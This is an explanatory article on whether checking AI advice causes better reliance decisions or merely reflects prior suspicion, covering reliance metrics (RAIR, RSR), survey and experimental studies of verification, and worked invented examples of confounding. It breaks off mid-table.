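# Reverse causation between checking effort and appropriate reliance on AI

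## How checking effort and reliance are measured

People can often check an AI system's advice before they act on it. Researchers want to know whether checking helps people rely on the AI appropriately, which means following its advice when the advice is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People tend to check an answer they already suspect, so finding that they decide better when they check more would not by itself show that the checks helped.

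Suppose someone asks a chatbot which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, one of six questions that Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) put to 199 people in *The Decision to Verify*. The chatbot answers "Asian elephants". The person half remembers a story about dolphins, searches the web, finds a dolphin study from 2001 and an elephant study from 2006, and rejects the chatbot's answer. The search may have caused the rejection. But a person with dolphins in mind might have rejected the answer anyway, in which case the search only supplied a reference for a decision already made out of doubt. An observer would see a wrong answer, a search and a correct rejection in both cases.

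A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them correlate. The obvious candidate here is suspicion, the person's belief before any check that this particular answer may be wrong. In reverse causation, the supposed outcome, or the doubt that leads to it, brings about the supposed cause, as when a person who has almost decided to reject an answer searches for reasons to do so. A mediator carries the effect of a treatment to an outcome. Checking would be a mediator if a warning label made people search more and the searching made them reject more wrong answers. Confounding and reverse causation overlap here because the doubt that prompts the search is often the beginning of the rejection.

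Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, argue for separating skepticism, verification and reliance. A person may doubt an answer and still rely on it, or reject it without checking anything. Of the 18 studies they classify, all examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism. None examined both skepticism and verification, the combination needed for the elephant case.

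### First answer, advice, final answer

To measure reliance on a single question, researchers need two answers from the same person. The person gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, borrowed this procedure from older research on human advisers. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell what the advice changed. Someone who answers correctly after seeing correct advice may have judged the advice well, or may have already known the answer. Studies of checking also need an optional step between the advice and the final answer, in which the person can open a source or run a search.

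The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues count only the four in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. If the AI agrees with the first answer and the person keeps it, we can't tell whose judgement they relied on. If they change it, they relied on neither. The table lists all eight combinations, with counts for an invented person who answers 40 yes-or-no questions.

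| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name in Schemmer and colleagues | Counts towards | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | RAIR | 6 |
| wrong | right | wrong | incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | RAIR | 4 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | RSR | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | RSR | 2 |
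| right | right | right | none | neither | 18 |
| right | right | wrong | none | neither | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | none | neither | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | right | none | neither | 1 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the trials where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person ended with the right answer by following the AI. Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the trials where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept the right answer. In symbols:

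$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{CA}_i}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{IA}_i}$$

The sums run over trials. $\mathrm{CA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer on trial $i$ was wrong and the advice was right, and $\mathrm{CAIR}_i$ is 1 if $\mathrm{CA}_i$ is 1 and the final answer was right. $\mathrm{IA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and $\mathrm{CSR}_i$ is 1 if $\mathrm{IA}_i$ is 1 and the final answer was right. All four are 0 otherwise. The person in the table has a RAIR of 6/10 = 0.60 and an RSR of 6/8 = 0.75. The remaining 22 trials count toward neither ratio. Because the RSR uses only eight trials, a different decision on one of them would change it by 12.5 percentage points. Later work such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the formulas unchanged.

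This way of counting gives odd results when people can check answers. RAIR treats a person as following the AI if they end on the same answer as the AI, so someone who ignored the advice and found the answer on a website scores the same as someone who took the AI's word for it. In the last row of the table, the person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, but the person ended up right, perhaps because of a search. That may be the most useful check of the 40, but it counts towards neither ratio.

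### Why it takes two numbers

A person who always rejects the AI's advice has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and a person who always follows it has the reverse. Each gets a perfect score on one measure without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the same point about users who strongly resist AI, who avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections.

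Reading RSR and RAIR together can also correct a mistaken conclusion drawn from one of them alone. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right on half of the 16 reviews. Among those who saw only the advice, RSR was 71.87% and RAIR was 29.59%. They switched to the AI's answer about 28% of the time when it contradicted a right first answer, and about 30% of the time when it contradicted a wrong one. These rates suggest that people mostly kept their own answer whether the advice was right or wrong, and not that they could recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues infer from the high RSR. A second group, who also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict, switched about 31% of the time after wrong advice and 39% after right advice. This group distinguished right from wrong advice at least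 somewhat, although its RSR was slightly lower (69.45%).

General distrust of the AI raises relative self-reliance (RSR) and lowers relative AI reliance (RAIR) without making anyone better at spotting errors, so researchers who report only RSR can mistake distrust for good judgement.

### One trial at a time

RAIR and RSR describe a person over many trials. To connect a particular check with a particular decision, researchers instead use the yes-or-no outcome of each qualifying trial, meaning a trial on which exactly one of the first answer and the advice was right. The outcome is "yes" if the person's final answer was right. It is called correct AI reliance when only the advice was right, and correct self-reliance when only the first answer was right. All other trials have no outcome, and coding them as "no" would be a mistake because the person had no opportunity to succeed.

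*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from two AI agents, defines the corresponding failures as conditional probabilities. Under-reliance is the probability that a team keeps its first answer, given that this answer was wrong and the right one appeared in the AI output. Over-reliance is the probability that a team switches, given that its first answer was right and at least one AI guess was wrong. With a single adviser and yes-or-no questions, these reduce to 1 − RAIR and 1 − RSR.

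*Raising the Stakes* (2025) relates decision time to correct AI reliance and correct self-reliance in an AI-supported diagnosis task. In the low-stakes group, longer decisions were associated with lower odds of correct AI reliance (odds ratio 0.58) and higher odds of correct self-reliance (3.09). If people had spent the extra time checking effectively, both should have risen. Instead, people seem to have taken longer when they were inclined to reject the advice, whether or not it was correct. In the high-stakes group, the link between decision time and correct self-reliance nearly disappeared.

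### What counts as checking effort

Checking effort is how much work a person puts into testing an AI answer before deciding. Researchers do not observe it directly, and the proxies they use differ considerably in what they leave out.

Click logs are the simplest measure of checking effort. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports how often users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on the references in an answer. Both rates were below 25% on every platform; ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses browsing records from a panel of users to classify what each person did after seeing a results page. People very rarely clicked on a source cited in Google's AI-written summary. But the classification is based on the next page visited and the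 first three cited links, so a person who checks the summary by typing a new query is recorded as "continuing to search", as is a person who has moved on to another question. People may also click on a source without reading it.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, nearly all checking may well have happened away from the cited links. Only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. The design encouraged this by placing a web search button just below the chatbot, but a log of citation clicks would have recorded almost none of the web checking.

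Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the address of each page a participant had open and count the pages per question. This is a clear improvement on counting clicks, but the extension did not record what people did within a page or which answers they found there. Participants could delete addresses from the record, and some may have used another browser window to avoid the tracking. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. Counting pages also makes glancing at five pages look like more effort than reading one carefully.

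Decision time is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because it mixes checking with hesitation and reading speed. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with AI advice. People took about half as long over the final answer when the advice matched their first answer. They took four times as long with a written explanation as with none, and 1.9 times as long with highlighting in the data table, which conveyed the same information. Final answers were right on 66.8% of trials that took more than 20 seconds, compared with 75.1% of those that took less than two. This is more likely because people slow down on trials that are hard for them or on which the AI disagrees with them than because thinking does harm.

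*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides an even clearer example of reverse causation, since its task offered nothing to look up. For each of 160 photographs, 377 people estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their estimate with a slider. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, when people took longer after seeing the advice, they were more likely to revise and made larger revisions. Kovach and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because the time is partly a result of deciding whether and how far to move the slider.

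Only self-report can measure checking done in the head, such as recalling a fact or redoing a sum. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) uses the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, because time may not capture how much effort a person feels. The same study found that much of the effort in AI-assisted work goes into writing the prompt, so a rating of the whole task overstates the checking. Yazan and colleagues decided against asking about sources after every question because the repetition tires people and some may not want to say. People also report their effort after they have decided, and someone who has just rejected an answer may remember a more thorough check than the one they made.

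None of these measures shows whether a check succeeded. Someone who opens a page and misses the relevant line leaves the same log as someone who finds it, and may take the same amount of time.

### How far studies agree

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty of them used a sequence of two or more steps, in which participants answered before and after seeing the advice. The metrics varied much more. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final answers, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance (RAIR), nine relative self-reliance (RSR) and eight under-reliance. Ten experiments followed the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, ten followed an older one that compares the advice with the final answer and ignores the initial answer, and two assessed whether the AI's influence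 helped or harmed the decision. Raees and Papangelis conclude that there is "limited consensus" on common measurements.

Measures with the same name can give different results for the same behaviour. The invented person with 40 trials, for example, has three different rates of over-reliance, depending on the formula. By the logic of RSR, the rate is 25%, because the person gave up a right answer on 2 of the 8 trials where the first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. The older approach also includes trials where the first answer was already wrong, which gives 5 out of 12 trials with wrong advice, or 42%. The formula in the review's appendix divides by all the trials on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, which gives 2 out of 18, or 11%.

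Checking effort is measured less well than reliance. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers introduce methods to make people engage more with the advice but barely measure how they engage. Even careful experiments tend to measure only effort or only reliance. Schemmer and colleagues recorded first answers but no checks. Yazan and colleagues counted pages for every question, but they showed the chatbot's answer from the start, so their data include no first answers from which to calculate RAIR or RSR.

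## Why people check some AI answers and not others

Suspicion can distort the apparent effect of checking only if people check because they doubt a particular answer. Logs of clicks and page visits do not record motives. Someone who opens a source because an answer looks wrong leaves the same record as someone whose employer requires every answer to be checked. Researchers have learned about motives mostly from surveys, and from a few experiments in which they chose which answers would be wrong.

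### The reasons people give

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. An open question asked whether people check generative AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a valid answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 11% (99 people) said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know.

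That 11% is probably an underestimate, because it includes only people who happened to mention suspicion in a short written answer. Someone who wrote only that they use Google may still use it mainly to check AI answers that look odd. The 11% is also a share of people, so it doesn't measure how many checks begin with suspicion.

Respondents gave several reasons for checking that don't depend on how the particular answer looks. Many check "to make sure" or "just in case", or because they know that AI makes mistakes. Some learned this from references that turned out not to exist. Others check when the topic is important, the work is for a client, or a mistake would make them look stupid.

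People who don't check said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would use up the time the AI was supposed to save. They seem to weigh the time a check takes against the harm an error could do. One respondent rarely checks because nothing they use AI for matters enough, but said they would run a normal search if they suspected something was wrong. Nearly all of such a person's checks follow from suspicion, so people who seldom check may show the strongest link between doubt and checking.

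Another respondent always checks except on subjects they know well enough to judge the answer themselves. Their doubt is about their own knowledge, which is a separate confounder because someone who knows little about a subject is more likely both to check and to start from a wrong first answer.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 American AI users to select all their reasons for double-checking from a list. The most common were wanting accurate information for themselves (58.5%), wanting accuracy before sharing it (52.2%) and wanting to test how accurate the AI is (39.8%), followed closely by high stakes (38.9%). An answer that "seems suspect or unreliable" was also on the list, but not among the top three reasons. People were more divided over the statement that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false. Their average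 rating was 3.12 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so a good number of them must have agreed.

### Checking as routine

If most checking is habit, suspicion can distort the results less. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) makes the fullest case that checking is habitual. Pyae asked 153 people, mostly students who often used chatbots, how far they agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers and that they double-check its information before acting on it. About two thirds agreed that they double-check. Trust and checking were almost completely uncorrelated (r = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people can do without distrusting the chatbot. One participant usually trusted the chatbot's response when they had given it all the necessary data, but always checked it.

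Work rules can have the same effect. Company policy requires one respondent to the survey by Kelley and colleagues to check every AI response, whatever they think of the response. A general belief about chatbots can also lead people to check. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) quotes a participant who repeated a question on a website because chatbots "sometimes make things up", but who did not complain about the answer they had just received.

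The correlation is weak evidence. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and a single question measures a broad attitude noisily, which pulls correlations towards zero. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same rating to every item, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. These data are consistent with trusting people checking modestly less. Yazan and colleagues recorded page visits instead of asking about habits, and found that people with more trust checked less and that people checked the web more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

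A more basic problem with using Pyae's result against reverse causation is that Pyae compared people by their general trust in chatbots, whereas suspicion is doubt about one answer. A person can trust a chatbot on most things and still recheck its calculus because it has got calculus wrong before, as one of Pyae's participants did. If everyone did this, general trust might not predict who checks, even though each person would be checking the answers they doubted. Pyae's study is therefore better evidence that people who check are not especially distrustful than that their checks are unrelated to doubt.

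### Effort people choose and effort an item demands

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's judgements about their own knowledge and thinking, have dealt with a similar problem. *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition* (Koriat, Ma’ayan and Nussinson, 2006) distinguishes two sources of effort. Effort is goal-driven when a person chooses to try harder because the result matters, as when a student works harder for an important exam. It is item-driven ("data-driven" in the paper) when difficult material requires it, as when the student gets stuck on one page.

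These two reasons for spending effort predict opposite relations between effort and confidence. A student who spends longer on a page because it matters should end up more confident of knowing it, while one who spends longer because the page is hard should end up less confident, partly because the student takes the struggle as a sign of difficulty.

To test this, Koriat and colleagues had 20 students study 60 pairs of Hebrew words, taking as long as they needed over each pair. After each pair, the students estimated their chance of later recalling the second word when they saw the first. Their average estimate was 67.6% for pairs they had studied for less than their median time and 43.9% for pairs they had studied longer. They were right to expect worse recall of the pairs they had studied longer. About four months later, they recalled 3.9% of those pairs and 10.9% of the others.

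When experimenters set the study time, longer study generally improves recall and raises people's estimates of how much they will recall. The correlation turns negative when people set their own time, because they spend longer on the hard pairs. Koriat and colleagues therefore describe study time as a symptom of item difficulty.

In a later experiment, the researchers made some pairs worth one point and others worth three. They expected students to study the three-point pairs longer and feel more confident about them. Among pairs worth the same number of points, they expected longer study to go with lower confidence, as before. Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues (2014) summarise the 2006 research as evidence that adults can show both relations in the same situation.

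The distinction applies fairly well to checking. A patient who looks up every dosage because a mistake could be dangerous is making a goal-driven effort. Someone who keeps opening pages because the chatbot's answer clashes with what they remember is making an item-driven effort. If researchers pool the two, the correlations of checking with confidence and with correct decisions could each be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which kind of effort is more common.

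Checking differs from studying in two ways. First, a check can settle a doubt completely, so a person who searches for ten minutes because an item is difficult may still end up very confident if they find a clear source. Second, people can find a question hard without suspecting that the AI's answer is wrong.

The wording of a questionnaire can also mix up the effort a task demands with the effort a person chooses to spend. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* describes an experiment with six listening tasks in which people's ratings of demanded effort varied from task to task, while their ratings of chosen effort stayed about the same. So a question about how much effort a check took may measure how hard the answer was to verify rather than how careful the person was.

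### Whether people check wrong answers more

Surveys can't show whether people check the answers that are wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, could measure this because they prepared the AI's answers in advance. They recruited 275 people in the United States and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks, leaving 192. Most had a university degree and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether the allergy drug Benadryl contains more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort. The AI's answer was on the screen from the start, and it was wrong for four of the eight questions. People could open source links or use a Google search panel before deciding, and the software logged both.

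Villavicencio and colleagues randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The baseline group saw the answer with no information about uncertainty. A second group saw one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had been less certain of. The table gives the study's estimates in percent.

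| Uncertainty display | Web searches, AI right | Web searches, AI wrong | Link clicks, AI right | Link clicks, AI wrong | Agreed with AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 26.5 | 33.2 | 39.3 | 85.1 | 67.4 | 65.7 |
| Whole answer | 21.7 | 33.3 | 47.5 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| Reasoning steps | 14.8 | 31.6 | 20.2 | 36.6 | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Individual words | 35.4 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 60.8 | 73.0 | 64.8 |

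In all four groups, people searched and clicked more when the AI was wrong, but Villavicencio and colleagues report no significant difference in checking for the baseline group or the group that saw shaded words. People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step made significantly more web searches and clicked significantly more links when the AI was wrong. People who saw one percentage for the whole answer were significantly more likely to say they had based their decision on an internet search when the AI was wrong (about 51% of the time) than when it was right (40%).

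The paper's link-click rates are inconsistent. For the reasoning-step display, the text gives rates of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, while the table gives 20.2% and 36.6%. The table's figures are more plausible, because the text elsewhere puts the group's overall rate at 31.8%, and an overall rate should lie between the rates for right and wrong answers.

In the baseline group, the estimate of 85.1 for wrong answers has a confidence interval that runs up to 103.3, which is impossible for a share of trials, so this row may count clicks instead. The paper reports no significant difference between right and wrong answers, but the interval for right answers (27.7 to 51.0) does not overlap with the one for wrong answers (67.0 to 103.3). Because this group's situation was the closest to using an ordinary chatbot, these problems make the study weak evidence that ordinary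 users check right and wrong answers equally often.

The effects of the displays are clearer, since people did not choose which one they saw. The reasoning-step display reduced checking. People clicked links on 31.8% of trials, compared with 55.7% in the baseline group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. It did not make them agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, and one participant said they had not verified anything because the AI had already summarised the key information. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% without significantly changing how much people checked.

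None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Always agreeing with the AI would have been right 50% of the time, and every group scored between 61% and 66%. The group with the reasoning-step display checked far less than the baseline group but was about as accurate. The checks they skipped may not have helped much on such hard questions, or the display may have made up for them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the display changed both how much people checked and what they knew about the answer.

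Some of the extra checking of wrong answers surely came from suspicion. One participant said that at around 50% uncertainty they "had to really dig" to check the response, and another wanted to double-check when they saw many red words. But each question had one fixed AI answer, so the right and wrong answers belonged to different questions. The four questions with wrong answers may have been harder to settle, which would also lead to more searching. One person in the baseline group checked every answer with their own research, as a routine checker would.

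The study also did not measure doubt before people checked. Participants rated their confidence in the AI's answer when they gave their own final answer, and by then a search could already have changed it. One participant found that some links did not work and took this as a sign that the AI had made a mistake, so the check caused the doubt. A researcher who used the confidence rating as a measure of suspicion would mistake an effect of checking for its cause.

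Even the self-reports of checking depended on how the check turned out. When the whole answer had a single percentage, people clicked links more often if the AI was wrong, but they were less likely to say they had based their decision on the links (50.7%, against 64.6% when the AI was right). The questionnaire asked what people had based their final answer on, so someone who opened two links and found nothing useful had checked but could truthfully leave the box for links empty.

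### When suspicion misses the errors

People can be poor at judging which AI answers to doubt. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Each person was randomly shown either a right or a wrong answer. Some of the errors were large. One wrong answer calculated acceleration by multiplying mass by force, and another gave a maximum daily drug dose of 7,400 mg instead of 2,400 mg. Before learning whether the answer they saw was right, people rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63.

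The label showing the AI's confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. People who saw high confidence rated the answer at 3.77, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Medical answers received slightly lower ratings than the others, whether or not they were right. The participants had no decision to make and nothing to look up, so they may not have read very critically. In the baseline group of Villavicencio and colleagues, confidence in the AI's answer differed much more between right answers (4.20) and wrong ones (2.80), but those people could search before giving their rating.

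Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when something looks suspicious may not check an answer that contains only errors they can't spot. They also expect checking habits to change as models make fewer or subtler mistakes. If the obvious mistakes disappear first, people who rely on suspicion will see fewer signs that an answer needs checking.

Suspicion can lead to reverse causation even when it is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Someone who distrusts all medical answers will check them more and reject them more, including the right ones. So even if people check right and wrong answers equally often, suspicion may still influence what they check. To find out, researchers would need to measure a person's doubt before that person starts checking.

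The size of the bias depends on how many checks suspicion prompts. Suppose someone finds 20 out of 100 answers suspicious. If they check only those 20, they doubted every answer they checked and none of the rest. Now suppose they also routinely check half of all answers, suspicious or not. The routine covers 50 answers, including 10 suspicious ones, and they check the other 10 suspicious ones as well. They doubted a third of the 60 answers they have now checked. The checked and unchecked answers differ less than before, but the person still doubted none of the 40 unchecked answers.

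Even when a rule requires people to check every answer, suspicion can still determine how hard they check. The respondent whose company requires a check of every response also said that they run suspect ones through another tool. A yes-or-no record would list all of these answers as checked, but a measure of effort would still be higher for the ones the respondent doubted.

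## How a check that does nothing can appear to work

On trials where the AI is wrong, checking can go together with keeping a right answer for three different reasons.

### Three causal structures

In the simplest case, checking improves the decision. A person wavers between their own answer and the AI's, opens a source, learns that the AI is wrong and keeps their answer. Without the source, they would have switched to the AI's. A causal diagram would have an arrow from the check to the decision, and anything that made people check more would also make them decide better.

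In confounding, suspicion causes both the check and the rejection. A person who doubts the advice as soon as they read it is more likely to search and, separately, more likely to keep their own answer, but the search does not affect the decision. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives a parallel example about cigarette lighters. People who carry lighters may have more strokes because they are more likely to smoke, so taking the lighters away would not prevent any strokes.

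Broader attitudes can have the same effect as doubt about one answer. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people with high trust checked the chatbot's answers by questioning it further and avoided outside sources. Their trust affected both where they checked and what they believed. Confidence in the first answer may have a similar effect. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that it may influence whether people follow advice that contradicts them.

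In strict reverse causation, the person decides to reject the advice and then checks it, perhaps to find a reference to cite. This can happen even when the data show the final answer coming after the check, because people can make up their minds well before they submit an answer. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, the time people took after seeing the advice was likewise partly a result of their decision. The time they had taken over their first estimate, which a later revision could not have affected, did not predict revision on its own.

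Confounding and strict reverse causation differ in whether the person has already decided when the check begins. Someone who is only suspicious might still change their mind if they found a good source, unlike someone who has already decided, but a log of page visits looks the same for both.

You also can't tell from a log whether a check is effective or is a useless step that people take when they're suspicious. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 trials, the person's first answer is always right and the AI's advice is always wrong. People check the advice in 560 trials and keep their answer in 352 of those, or 63%. They keep it in 148 of the 440 trials they don't check, or 34%. Checking may raise the chance of keeping a right answer from 34% to 63%. Or it may do nothing, and the checked trials may include more advice that people already doubted. Both explanations fit these counts exactly, so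 no statistical test on the counts can show which is correct. More trials would only measure the same correlation more precisely.

The definitions of RAIR and RSR do remove one possible confounder, which is whether the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People engage much less with advice that agrees with them. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in an AI explanation as an attention test, on a question where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, and 87% of the people who saw the instruction failed to follow it. With yes-or-no answers, the AI contradicts the first answer on every qualifying trial, so agreement can't explain a difference between checked and unchecked trials, although how much people doubt advice that contradicts them still varies.

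### A check with no effect

An invented data set shows how large the distortion can be. It has 1,000 wrong-advice trials, where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and 1,000 right-advice trials, where the reverse was true. The wrong-advice trials determine RSR and the right-advice trials determine RAIR.

Suspicion is somewhat accurate. It is high on 60% of wrong-advice trials and 30% of right-advice trials. People check the advice on 80% of trials where their suspicion is high and 20% where it is low. They keep their own answer on 70% of high-suspicion trials and 20% of low-suspicion trials whether or not they check, so checking has no effect on any decision.

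| Advice | Suspicion | Checked | Trials | Kept own answer | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | high | yes | 480 | 336 | 144 |
| wrong | low | yes | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| wrong | high | no | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| wrong | low | no | 320 | 64 | 256 |
| right | high | yes | 240 | 168 | 72 |
| right | low | yes | 140 | 28 | 112 |
| right | high | no | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| right | low | no | 560 | 112 | 448 |

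A researcher who had not measured suspicion would add up the high and low rows. On wrong-advice trials, keeping one's own answer is the right decision, so

$$\mathrm{RSR}_{\text{checked}}=\frac{336+16}{480+80}=62.9\%\qquad \mathrm{RSR}_{\text{unchecked}}=\frac{84+64}{120+320}=33.6\%$$

On right-advice trials, following the AI is the right decision, so

$$\mathrm{RAIR}_{\text{checked}}=\frac{72+112}{240+140}=48.4\%\qquad \mathrm{RAIR}_{\text{unchecked}}=\frac{18+448}{60+560}=75.2\%$$

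Checking seems to raise RSR by 29.2 percentage points and to lower RAIR by 26.7. This useless check would look like an excellent defence against AI errors in a study that reported only RSR, and harmful in one that reported only RAIR.

The difference in RSR is the product of two quantities:

$$(0.70-0.20)\times\big[P(\text{high}\mid\text{checked})-P(\text{high}\mid\text{unchecked})\big]=0.50\times(0.857-0.273)=0.292$$

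The first factor is how much more often people keep their answer when suspicion is high, and the second is how much more common high suspicion is among checked trials than among unchecked ones. For RAIR, keeping one's own answer is the mistake, so the same calculation has a minus sign and gives −0.50 × (0.632 − 0.097) = −0.267.

If either quantity is zero, the distortion disappears. If people checked 60% of high-suspicion trials and 40% of low-suspicion ones, instead of 80% and 20%, the false differences would shrink to +9.6 points for RSR and −8.5 for RAIR. If they checked both kinds of trial at the same rate, as purely routine checkers would, there would be no difference.

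Combining the two kinds of trial into one accuracy figure doesn't solve the problem. In the example, people end up right on 57.0% of all checked trials and 57.9% of unchecked ones because the opposite shifts in RSR and RAIR almost cancel. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes similar masking. Overall accuracy was similar across its AI designs, but participants who received recommendations tended to need less evidence to reach a conclusion.

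The cancelling also depends on equal numbers of right-advice and wrong-advice trials. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. On average, the AI correctly contradicted the person in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. If the invented data had two right-advice trials for every wrong-advice trial, people would be right on 54.5% of checked trials and 64.3% of unchecked ones, so the useless check would appear to reduce accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

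### A check that works half the time

Now suppose a check reveals the truth half the time, and people then always answer correctly. The other half of the time, they find nothing useful and behave as before. They are as suspicious as before and choose what to check in the same way.

People check 560 trials with wrong advice. On 280 of them, they learn the truth and always keep their right answer. On the other 280, they keep it 62.9% of the time, the same rate as without checking, which adds 176 trials. RSR on checked trials is therefore 456/560, or 81.4%, a true gain of 18.6 points over the 62.9% it would have been without the checks.

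They also check 380 right-advice trials. They learn the truth on 190 and follow the AI on all of them. On the other 190 they follow it at the old rate of 48.4%, or 92 times. RAIR on checked trials is 282/380, or 74.2%, a true gain of 25.8 points.

| | Checked | Unchecked | Naive difference | True gain on checked trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSR, check has no effect | 62.9% | 33.6% | +29.2 | 0 |
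| RAIR, check has no effect | 48.4% | 75.2% | −26.7 | 0 |
| RSR, check works half the time | 81.4% | 33.6% | +47.8 | +18.6 |
| RAIR, check works half the time | 74.2% | 75.2% | −1.0 | +25.8 |

Checking helps people accept good advice (RAIR) more than it helps them reject bad advice (RSR). The naive comparison hides the gain in RAIR and makes the gain in RSR look more than twice its true size, so a researcher would probably conclude that checking protects people from bad advice but does nothing to help them accept good advice.

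These true gains apply only to the trials people chose to check. If they had also checked the other 440 wrong-advice trials, RSR on those trials would have risen by 33.2 points. Checking was less useful on the wrong-advice trials where people chose to do it, because they were already suspicious and would have rejected most of the bad advice anyway. On right-advice trials, checking was more useful where people chose to do it. Checking the other 620 would have raised RAIR on them by only 12.4 points, because people were already following most of that advice. So an employer could not predict the effect of making everyone check everything, even from a perfect estimate of what checking achieved for suspicious people.

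### Reading RSR and RAIR together

The first version of the example suggests a simple test. If RSR is higher and RAIR is lower on checked trials than on unchecked ones, people rejected the AI more often on checked trials, whether it was right or wrong. If both are higher, people were better at telling right advice from wrong, as they would be if checking worked. The decision-time results in *Raising the Stakes* show opposite signs for RSR and RAIR in real data.

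Schemmer and colleagues use the same logic to argue that the highlighted words in their hotel-review experiment did not simply make people rely on the AI more, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly. The argument is sound, but the data support it only weakly. With a standard error of about three points in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a fall in RSR somewhat larger than the small one it measured.

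Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell signals from noise, puts numbers on the two patterns. Berger and colleagues treat following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. On qualifying trials, the hit rate is RAIR and the false alarm rate is 1 − RSR. Two quantities then describe a person's behaviour:

$$d'=z(\mathrm{RAIR})-z(1-\mathrm{RSR})\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(\mathrm{RAIR})+z(1-\mathrm{RSR})\big]$$

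Here $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Discrimination, $d'$, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and is zero when people cannot tell them apart. The response bias, $c$, is positive when people generally lean towards rejecting advice and negative when they lean towards accepting it.

| Trials in the example | RSR | RAIR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
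| Unchecked | 33.6% | 75.2% | 0.26 | −0.55 |
| Checked, check has no effect | 62.9% | 48.4% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
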